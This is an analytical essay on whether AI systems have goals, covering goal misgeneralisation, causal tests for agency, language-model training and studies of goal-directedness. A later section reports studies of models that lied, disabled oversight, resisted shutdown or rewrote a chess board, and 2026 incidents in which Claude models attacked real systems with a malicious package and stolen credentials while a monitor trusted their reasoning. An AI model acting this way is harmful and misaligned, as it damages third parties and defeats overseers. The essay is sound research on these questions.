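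A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the network had a goal. It might have learned a set of habits, such as moving right and jumping when something is in the way, which it follows wherever the coin is. On this view, goal misgeneralisation is a familiar problem with fitted functions, in which two rules agree on all the training examples and the data cannot determine which one the network learns.

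Langosco and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this reply. Their system had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward during training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible had no discernible effect on them. To test whether the actor followed the critic's estimates, the researchers made the final wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so a system that maximised this estimate would have stopped there. The actor went straight through in all 114 cases. "Move right" describes its behaviour better than any objective the researchers found in the critic. They also state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

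The researchers measured an attributed goal. Their formal definition compares how probable a path is if the system is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the system is following an arbitrary fixed policy. A network made entirely of habits would get the same result if it took the same path. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. Describing these systems as having goals is useful here because it helps predict which abilities they keep when the level changes.

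Settling the matter requires looking inside the network. Mini and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a network trained with the cheese near the top right corner. They found eleven groups of internal signals that tracked where the cheese was, and by editing these signals they could partly steer the mouse to places they chose. This resembles changing the target $g$ in the greenhouse program, and it counts against the view that such a network can contain only fixed habits. But the cheese was only one of several things that drew the mouse.

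### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to define agency by experiment. They defined an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that can step left or right on ice. It goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right finds it with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and stepping left with probability 0.3. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. The experimenter then breaks the connection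 between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. If the mouse's rule no longer responds to the position of the cheese, it had responded because the choice affected whether the mouse got the cheese. Given enough experiments like this, their algorithms identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

A classifier fails the test once its training has finished, because it gives the same scan the same label whatever doctors do with the label. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this case, but they rule out an existing thermostat for a similar reason. Like the greenhouse rule, it would carry on as before if the heater started to cool the room.

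The process that trains the classifier is a more complicated case. It adapts if the designers change the loss, as with the fire alarm in a more expensive house. But if it learns from a fixed file, it will produce the same rule however residents respond to the alarms. A process that retrains on new records does adapt to the effects of its rule. If interest rates stopped affecting the bank's borrowers, the bank's retraining would settle at 0.2 instead of 0.25.

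On this definition, a trained policy such as the CoinRun network is generally not an agent, because its parameters no longer change, but the reinforcement learning process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The fitted-function picture was therefore partly right, since the function that an engineer could print out often isn't an agent. But companies seldom ran the function alone. The Mitos bookshop, for example, kept updating its recommender, so the recommender and its updates together could adapt.

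Fixed parameters do not always rule out agency either. The greenhouse program that measures how the heater responds and stores the result as $k$ passes the test even though its code never changes. A trained network could also pass if it had a memory, or if its input described how its actions work.

*Discovering Agents* also applies the test to a proposed safeguard for recommenders. The safeguard would reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the click data would differ, which would change the click model and therefore the policy. The system would be adapting to how it influences people, which the safeguard was meant to prevent. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a similar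 comparison to define tampering. Under their definition, a recommender exploits its users if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving one out can turn a decision into a goal or the reverse, and that their algorithm treats two agents with a shared goal as one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the algorithm can find an agent in one description of a system and none in another that is essentially equivalent. The paper replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure, based on how accurately one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that they serve a given goal. Researchers have since tested language models for goal-directedness.

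## Language models as predictors and as agents, 2020–2026

Large language models in everyday use keep a record of the conversation, and their input can describe how their actions work, so they can pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents even with fixed parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In 2020 people mostly used OpenAI's GPT-3 to continue a text they had started. By 2026 companies were running its successors as agents that operate computers for hours at a time. These networks still turn text into probabilities, so describing them as fitted functions is still accurate, though incomplete. Engineers have changed how they train the networks and what they connect them to.

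### From prediction to tools

The first stage, pretraining, is supervised learning on an enormous collection of text, which already contains the correct answers. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the text "Once upon a time", where the next word is very likely "there". A network that gives "there" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on this word, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. AlphaGo's first stage followed the same rule, with moves in place of words. The network's prediction doesn't change the next word in a finished document, so the only goal that clearly applies here is the training objective.

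To generate text, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If it adds "there" to "Once upon a time", the next input is "Once upon a time there". The network's later inputs therefore depend on its earlier outputs, even though its parameters stay the same. Ross and colleagues analysed this situation, in which a policy learns from people's sequences but has to continue its own.

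Attributing goals can help an observer predict what a language model will write. If the model is given half a letter in which a tenant asks for a deposit back, the best guess is that the rest will give reasons for returning the money. An observer who guesses this attributes a goal to the letter's imagined writer, but need not attribute one to the network.

A network that continues text may answer a question with a list of further questions, since that is how many documents go on. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential remedy in 2022. Contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and the network learned to imitate them. Contractors also ranked several answers to the same request, and a second network learned to give each answer a score $r$ that agreed with the rankings. Reinforcement learning then looked for a policy $\pi$ whose answers scored well without moving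 too far from the imitating network $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is a whole answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from $\pi_0$. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter network trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training objective was now people's approval of a complete answer, so training could reinforce an early word for what it led to.

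Engineers later added training on tasks that a program can check. The network writes out its working and an answer, and receives a reward if the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Nobody specifies what the working should contain. Asking what would solve the problem helps predict what such a network will write, much as asking which move wins helped predict the moves of AlphaGo's second network.

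Finally, engineers place the network in a loop with tools. A surrounding program looks for commands in the network's output, runs them, adds the results to the text and calls the network again. This text begins with the user's task. If the task is to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees and the user mentions that the heater is connected backwards, a capable model can correct for this without any change to its parameters. If the user changes 20 to 25, the system works towards 25.

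| Stage | Source of the next input | What training rewards | Goal that begins to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Documents by people | Predicting the next token | Training objective |
| Generating text | The network's own output | (no training) | Attributed goal of a writer or character |
| Preference training | The network's own output | Approval of a whole answer | Training objective that depends on a reader |
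| Training on tasks | Its own output, sometimes tool results | Passing a check | Attributed goal of the system itself |
| Use with tools | Surroundings that its outputs have altered | (no training) | Goal stored in the system's input |

Whether the last row describes an internal goal depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The loop as a whole stores the objective in words and uses it to choose its outputs. Taken alone, the network receives the objective as an input, like the table of losses in Dietterich's medical program. Researchers would have to look inside the network to learn whether its internal signals represent the objective and whether those signals drive its choices.

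### Warnings against reading minds into prediction

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called the language model a "stochastic parrot" in 2021. They argued that it strings words together according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. They said readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to text written by people who intend to tell them something.

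Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, made a similar argument in more detail. When someone asks a question-answering program which country lies south of Rwanda and it answers "Burundi", the network at its core has computed which words are likely to follow the question. Shanahan wrote that it is "a profound category mistake" to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is, because a network can compute that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" without thereby knowing any fact about the world.

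Shanahan's objection resembles the argument that a fitted function cannot have goals, but he applied it only to the "bare-bones" network. He saw no category mistake in asking whether the whole program has beliefs. For a simple chatbot he still answered no, because it cannot check its sentences against the world it shares with its users. That reason depends on what the program can do, so it may no longer apply once engineers add equipment.

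Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected the view that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor. He described a series of systems in which talk of belief needs fewer caveats for each system than for the one before. The bare network does nothing until something runs it. A chatbot produces behavior, but it cannot go and check whether a particular pot is full of water. Next come systems that take in images, fetch web pages or run code, followed by a robot that can walk over to the pot and look.

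Shanahan argued in 2022 that a network trained on human preferences still models the distribution of words in human language, only slightly skewed. He imagined a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the country adores and the other half detests. Before this training, the network might complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or with an obscenity. After training on the approval of raters who favour neutrality, it writes something like "well-known politician".

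The mathematics supports this description and a rival one. The policy that solves Ouyang and colleagues' problem exactly is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Suppose the original probabilities are 0.45 for praise, 0.45 for the insult and 0.10 for the neutral phrase, and the scores are 0, 0 and 3. With $\beta=10$ the neutral phrase rises only to 13%, which is a slight skew. With $\beta=1$ it rises to 69%, and with $\beta=0.5$ to 98%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring answer approaches 100%. The same formula therefore covers both a model of human language and a policy that maximises approval, and a network can be any distance along the way from the first to the second.

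The denial of communicative intent also looks weaker after preference training. As Shanahan describes it, a chatbot has no conception of the person it is answering or of how its reply will affect that person's beliefs. Pretraining does not reward having one. But a rater's approval is an effect on a reader, so preference training rewards any computation that predicts that effect. This does not show that the network contains such a computation, but the training objective is no longer a reason to deny that it does.

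Shanahan wrote that the nature of the finished network matters more than the process that produced it. This seems right, and it would mean that training on approval doesn't prove a network has a goal, nor does training on prediction prove that it lacks one.

### Goals that belong to characters

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus suggested in the essay "Simulators" that a predictor and the text it generates can have quite different properties. A network trained to predict need not pursue any goal across all the texts it generates, even though a character in one of them may pursue a goal single-mindedly. Similarly, the laws of physics govern a football match without favouring either team.

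If the heading of a chess game's record names two grandmasters, a good predictor gives high probabilities to strong moves, but if it names two eight-year-olds, it gives higher probabilities to blunders. An observer who assumed that the network was trying to win would predict its output badly in the second case, but ascribing suitable goals and abilities to the players works in both. Janus used this idea to explain why a network gave a user a stupid answer to a question, then a clever one when asked how a super-smart AI would answer it. The network was continuing a text both times, and only the second text implied a clever speaker.

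The view depends on training having produced only a predictor. Training might instead have produced a mesa-optimiser, which could predict well in order to serve some other objective. Critics have also objected that naming a character does not explain how the network computes the character's lines. Preference training adds another difficulty because it makes one character, the helpful assistant, appear in nearly every conversation. If the same dispositions appear whatever the user writes, there is less reason to attribute them to a character rather than to the trained system.

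Shanahan and two colleagues developed the idea as role play in 2023, and it remains standard advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating a chatbot's first-person talk as pretence, because skilful language is not sufficient evidence of consciousness. It leaves open whether artificial minds are possible. Its main concern is inner experience, which is a separate question from whether a model has goals. A chess program can play to win without experiencing anything, and a system playing a character can still take actions with real effects.

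### Sutton's objection from reinforcement learning

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and had used the word "goal" throughout his career, made some of the sharpest criticisms. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that language models lack one. Patel answered that they have the goal of predicting the next token. "That's not a goal," said Sutton. "It doesn't change the world." He explained that tokens arrive whether or not the network predicts them, so predicting them has no effect.

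Sutton's second argument was about learning. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can find out whether it was mistaken. A language model in conversation gets no such signal, and its parameters do not change when the person's reply is unexpected. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem will often write that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton did not count this as surprise, by which he meant a lasting adjustment in response to what the world does.

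His first argument is correct for pretraining on a fixed collection of text, but it is less secure over several generations of models. If many people learn a neat explanation of a formula from a chatbot and repeat it in articles, the explanation becomes part of the next network's training text. Perdomo and colleagues' bank had the same kind of feedback loop. But a single training run still doesn't reward the network for influencing later training text.

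The argument does not apply to training on tasks, and Sutton did not say that it did. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that in mathematics "they can have a goal to find the proof". He added that mathematics resembles ordinary planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience. A model that spends hours running commands and reading the results is somewhere between the two. It sees the consequences of its actions, but it usually keeps what it has learned only while the text remains in its context.

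Sutton uses "goal" to mean a training objective, as he does in his textbook. He was judging prediction to be a poor objective, and his argument has little bearing on whether a network might represent some objective internally. He and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, as they explained in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

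### Measuring how hard a model tries

Attributed goals are open to experiment. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed asking whether a policy looks nearly optimal for many reward functions that pay out in only a few states. A difficulty with all such measures is that a weak system may fail at something it is pursuing as well as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow. If $R_\pi$ is the model's total reward, $R_{\pi_0}$ the reward from random choices and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ the reward from making full use of abilities at level $c$, then

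$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. Random pairs average 16 cm. If the model measures well enough to average 17.6 cm but actually averages 17 cm, it achieves 1 cm of a possible 1.6 cm improvement over random choice, so its score is $1/1.6$, or about 0.63. A model that measures less accurately could score 1 with lower towers.

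Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world of blocks. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, the standard deviation is 1 cm, and averaging 16 readings reduces it to 0.25 cm. The researchers first tested each ability separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then set larger tasks that combined the abilities, such as building two towers of nearly equal height, with three, four or five blocks and 30 random starts for each number of blocks. They used the separate results to simulate what each model could have achieved on the larger tasks.

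Most of the models fell short of their own abilities, mainly because they took far fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept collapsing. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

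Long inputs can make models less accurate, which might explain some of the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the separate steps in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, so input length did not fully explain the shortfall.

These scores support attributing to a model a goal that varies in strength and that a prompt can set, but they do not measure any other goal the model may have. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers also train models to be brief and finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring a block sixteen times. A low score could therefore mean that a model is only weakly goal-directed, or that it is pursuing something other than the task. The eight models tested are also weak by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers left out models that reason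 at length because these often invented the environment's replies.

### Looking for the goal inside

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the best study so far of what lies behind such behaviour. It tested GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, on text mazes ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time. Rotating the maze or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to its performance, so it was not relying on a habit like "move right", which may be all that the CoinRun network had learned.

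The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that this behaviour comes from text about games, in which keys usually mean progress. If so, an association from pretraining interfered with the goal in the prompt.

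To see how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained a small second network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal signals. The reconstructions had about 70% of squares correct. They usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but showed the walls poorly. The model's move was a best move on the reconstructed maze 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right in the reconstruction. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to seek the goal.

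That conclusion needs some care, because the model's moves agreed with the true maze about 87% of the time on average, more often than with the decoded map. Also, in a fairly open maze, two of the four directions often shorten the route, so even an arbitrary wrong move has a fair chance of looking right on a slightly different map. The decoded map explained 88% of errors in the most open mazes where errors occurred, but only 37% in the most closed ones.

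The model also showed signs of a plan. Before it had written any reasoning, a decoder could predict its next move from its internal signals 41.5% of the time, and its next five moves in the right order 7.3% of the time. Guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time. After the reasoning, the decoder's accuracy rose to 66.5% for the next move but fell for longer sequences.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to redirect the model by replacing its internal signals with signals from a maze in which the goal, or the model itself, was in a different place. Replacing them at a single layer, at the points where the decoder had found the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the signals at every layer, either where the model reads the maze or just before it gives its move. Replacing them where the model reads the maze is close to giving it a different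 maze. The study therefore shows that the network carries information about the goal it was following, but not that this information drives its choices. In this respect, the evidence for an internal goal is weaker than it is for the maze-solving mouse.

A model may also write down its goal, where both it and the researchers can read it. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 written plans from models playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, and the other three models in about 3% or less. The average gain was 5.19 territories on turns whose plans mentioned the objective and 4.08 on the rest. But Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it held more territory, and did so on every turn once it held 20 or more territories. Players in a strong position may both gain more and write more about winning,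 so mentioning the objective need not have caused the larger gains.

### What chimpanzees can teach about scheming

Researchers had meanwhile described models that lied to managers, disabled oversight or resisted shutdown. They used "scheming" for the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without noticing. Nim's longest sequence was a sixteen-sign request for an orange.

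Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, found similar weaknesses in the research on scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, few control conditions, unclear theory and overstated conclusions. GPT-4 had a researcher's help in one much-repeated story, in which it supposedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied about being blind to get past a CAPTCHA. The researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, one model rewrote the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accepted as good evidence. The study also counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, although these may just have been bad moves.

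Summerfield and colleagues' main alternative explanation is that models follow instructions. In many experiments, researchers told a model to achieve some aim at all costs and then revealed that its developers wanted to shut it down. Summerfield's group imagined a model that must recommend one dessert after learning that another is better. The conflict has the same structure, but nobody would call a model an existential risk for wavering over desserts. They also compared a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage tells us little about what the actor will do at home.

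This is a strong objection to crediting a model with a lasting hidden goal of its own, but a weaker one to crediting it with any goal at all, since following an instruction over many steps means working towards what the instruction describes. Summerfield and colleagues asked for better experiments because they took the risk seriously. They noted that agents already form subgoals that nobody gave them, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem.

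### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and find a piece of secret text. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a network configuration error had given them access.

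Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), added a fourth case. In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository to reach its fictional target. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's live database.

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The later assessment included the kind of comparison Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the surrounding story, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In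 the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time.

The researchers also replayed the run from chosen points with altered evidence. When they added signs of a real internet just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When they added a line stating outright that the host was live and not a replica, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

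Treating the assigned task as the model's goal explains its behavior in these runs very well. An observer who assumed that the model was trying to capture the flag would have made sense of hours of varied activity, including long detours to meet some condition for the next step. These detours resemble the subgoals of the delivery planners of the 1980s, except that no programmer had listed the available operators. Anthropic found no evidence that the model had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide anything from overseers, so the incidents are not evidence of scheming. Pursuing a goal that people had typed into the prompt was enough to cause the harm.

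One experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the system weighs a goal against fixed limits. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the text, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. A planner that stored the restriction alongside its objective would have obeyed it as reliably after three turns as after none. A network that continues text in keeping with what came just before might well behave as Mythos 5 did. Describing the model as a predictor is still informative here, even though the system was plainly acting.

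Training on tasks seems to affect the methods a model will use. Anthropic built a simplified copy of an attack that had occurred at another company, and none of its eight ordinary models carried it out. A variant of Claude Opus that researchers had trained to be more willing to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This supports a link between what training rewards and a model's general disposition, although the variant was purpose-built and the attack was deliberately easy. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents and interview its staff.

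### Is it still a tool?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defended the view that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic measures. On this view, events like these call for better engineering and ordinary precautions. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without resembling a separate species. They meant the view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They argued that a system that takes its instructions too literally will fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

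The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view "deeply wrong", particularly the claim that control needs no technical breakthrough. It objects that they conclude AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. Effects that arrive gradually at first could still become unlike anything before.

The incidents offer some support to each side. The failures came to light in tests, and the immediate cause was an ordinary engineering error, a mistake in setting up a network. Anthropic reports that the safeguards against hacking in its released products would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. Newer models also behaved better, taking severely harmful actions in about 30% of replications, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

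But the argument that bad systems fail early holds only if somebody notices the failure, and Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misconduct this serious. One of its monitors is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, including the acting model's written reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the written claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

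## Whether the statistical picture delayed recognition

By the time of the 2026 incidents, few people doubted that machine learning systems could act. Since the early 2000s, companies had been running systems that chose actions and so changed their own later data. Yet most researchers did not discuss such systems as agents for another decade or more. The fitted-function picture is an obvious possible cause, because someone who thinks of a model as a curve has little reason to ask what it is trying to do. But saying that the picture caused the delay implies that researchers would have taken arguments about machine goals seriously sooner if they had kept the vocabulary of planning agents that they used in 1986.

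We can test whether the statistical picture delayed recognition only indirectly, by comparing researchers who build systems that act, such as robots and game players, with those who build systems that predict, such as image classifiers. If the statistical picture was the obstacle, the first group should accept arguments about machine goals more readily. The gap should be widest for arguments that make sense only if a machine is working towards something. People who reject the arguments should also often say that a model is not the kind of thing that has goals.

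### Ninety-seven interviews

The most detailed data come from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, who interviewed 97 AI researchers. The interviews took place in February and March 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. Gates selected 92 of the researchers from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates presented two arguments, using the example of an AI system that runs a company.

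According to the alignment argument, highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. A company's owners might ask a system to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and find that nobody can write these conditions down precisely. According to the instrumental-incentives argument, such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals. If managers must approve the system's plans but only want to read a one-page memo, the system can leave out whatever might make them refuse.

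Maheen Shermohammed and Gates analysed the transcripts. They sorted the interviewees into fields twice, once by what each person said in the interview and once by their websites and scholarly profiles. One person could belong to several fields. The table gives the percentage in each field who called an argument valid at some point in the interview.

| Field | Alignment (own description) | Incentives (own description) | Alignment (profile) | Incentives (profile) |
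|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69 | 62 | 70 | 58 |
| Robotics | 80 | 40 | 62 | 50 |
| Vision | 38 | 50 | 43 | 53 |
| Language | 43 | 62 | 42 | 55 |
| Deep learning | 45 | 60 | 65 | 68 |
| Inference | – | – | 88 | 78 |
| Everyone who answered | 58 | 60 | 58 | 60 |

The first column matches what the causal claim predicts, but the rest of the table supports the claim much less. The deep learning figure rises from 45% to 65% when the labels come from profiles, which put about 25 people in that field instead of about 10. Shermohammed and Gates considered the profile labels more accurate.

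The incentives argument should have divided the fields most sharply, because a system has no reason to avoid being shut off unless it is pursuing something, whereas designers can write a bad objective even for a classifier. Yet reinforcement learning researchers accepted the argument about as often as language researchers did and, when grouped by profile label, slightly less often than the whole sample. The 40% figure for robotics represents two of five people.

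Researchers in inference, the field whose name is closest to statistics, have the highest figures in the table. If statistical training made it hard to think about machine goals, these researchers should have been among the hardest to convince. There were only nine of them, so this is also weak evidence.

Small groups make all these comparisons uncertain. About 16 people described their field as reinforcement learning and about 14 as vision. The gap between 69% and 38% has a standard error of

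$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69\times0.31}{16}+\frac{0.38\times0.62}{14}}\approx0.17$$

or 17 percentage points, so the usual 95% range for the true gap runs from about −3 to 65 points. Even that is generous, since vision is the lowest figure in its column and anyone comparing it with reinforcement learning has picked it after seeing the results. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) concluded that researchers in reinforcement learning and inference tended to be more sympathetic, but called the field analyses "chaotic" and said that nobody should trust them.

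At least 18 people called the alignment argument valid at one point and invalid at another, and the analysis counted them all as accepting it. Counting them as rejecting it would lower the overall figure from 58% to at most 39%. The people who tagged the transcripts could also see who had said what, and nobody systematically checked their work.

Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors invited replied. The invitation offered money and did not mention AI safety, so those who replied were not necessarily already worried. Gates thought it attracted friendly people with time to spare.

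People's reasons for rejecting the arguments may be more informative than the percentages. The most common objections to the incentives argument were that nobody would design the loss function that way, and that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Both objections are compatible with a model having goals. But people who raised the first were treating the goal as something designers write into the training objective, as Steinhardt had in 2015. By then, Hubinger and colleagues had been arguing for three years that training might produce a different objective inside the network. If the fitted-function picture affected these conversations, it probably affected where people looked for the goal.

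Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who called the alignment argument valid, 30 had never heard of alignment before. These 30 had careers in machine learning and accepted the argument within an hour of hearing it, which is evidence against the idea that their training had made it unthinkable. Lack of exposure might also explain some of the differences between fields, since researchers in reinforcement learning and inference were more likely than others to have heard of alignment, and vision researchers were less likely to have heard of AI safety. But it can't be the whole explanation, because having heard of alignment made only a modest difference to whether someone accepted the argument.

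### Tools and agents

In a later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked directly about machine goals. The 111 respondents, who had graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 37% agreed with it. Its average rating was 3.06, almost exactly neutral.

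Field found that people who agreed with this statement also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who thought that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field called the first group of beliefs "AI as controllable tool" and the second "AI as uncontrollable agent".

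| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The differences over goals are small compared with those over danger. Safety researchers and academics are half a point apart on whether AIs will be tools, and 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Correlations between the statements do not show that people fall into two camps. More than half of the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge, including many academics and engineers who did not think the risks were understated.

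One respondent wrote that language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This is close to the old category-mistake argument, which the survey shows still had some support among experts. The survey cannot show how much influence the argument had, because Field did not separate people who build systems that act from people who build predictors. About 10% of the people who received the survey answered it, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field was taking part in.

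Field also measured how well people knew AI safety terms, and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with them. Among those who knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to use some of the same means, 29% agreed that AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. About 23 people knew the term well, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The correlations between familiarity and beliefs about danger are somewhat more reliable. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

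Unfamiliarity could make people sceptical, but the causation could equally run the other way. Someone who thinks models are tools has little reason to read about instrumental convergence, while someone who is worried will look it up, and may take a job where everybody uses the term. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a breakdown of a larger survey from 2022, reports that people who had thought more about advanced AI were also more concerned about it, but here too the causation could run either way.

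Field's survey included an experiment that could in principle show which came first. It randomly assigned each person one of four short passages to read: a summary of alignment worries by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid account of near-term AI progress, or a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. People then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. With 87 people split across four passages, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

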